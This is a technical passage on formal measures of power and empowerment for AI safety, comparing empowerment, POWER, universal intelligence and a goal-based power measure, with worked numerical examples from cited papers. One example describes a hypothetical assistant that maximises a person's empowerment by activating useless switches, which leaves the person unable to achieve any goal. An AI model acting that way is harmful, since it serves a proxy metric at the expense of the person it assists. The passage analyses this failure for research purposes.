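| | 100 rooms, no skill | Two rooms, great skill |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 6.64 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| POWER with the agent's own policy | 0.50 | 0.67 |
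| Universal intelligence | Low | High |

The unskilled robot scores higher on empowerment and the original version of POWER because both measure what the best policy could do in its place. The skilled robot scores higher on universal intelligence, and would still do so if it were confined to a tiny space. Only POWER with the agent's own policy depends on both the rooms and the robot's skill.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes more extreme cases. An agent can observe everything about a hidden fact and have no empowerment, because its actions have no effect. If an agent can set $m$ switches unrelated to that fact, it can have $m$ bits of empowerment while knowing nothing about the fact.

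Irrelevant switches could be a practical problem if a robot assistant tried to maximise a person's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can activate either seven switches that serve none of the goals or four controls that each achieve one. With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the controls, the person can achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The assistant would therefore activate the switches and leave the person unable to achieve any of their goals.

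Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of power by Heitzig and Potham:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

$C(g)$ is the chance that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it, optionally discounted so that later success counts for less. With the controls, all four chances are 1 and $I$ is 2 bits. With the switches, all are 0 and $I$ is minus infinity. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. If $\zeta$ is 2, one goal that the person is certain to achieve gives 0 bits, while two goals with an even chance each give −1 bit. $C(g)$ depends on how the person would actually pursue each goal, so it reflects their skill and knowledge as well as their options.

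Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it is also not enough to measure how much the results reveal about which goal the person was pursuing. Suppose there are two goals and the controls work 90% of the time, so the results reveal 0.9 bits on average. If someone swaps the two controls without telling the person, the results still reveal 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

If a person can be certain of achieving any one of $N$ separate goals, their empowerment is at least $\log_2 N$ bits. The converse doesn't hold, because a person with high empowerment may be unable to achieve any of those goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem, but someone has to choose which goals to include.
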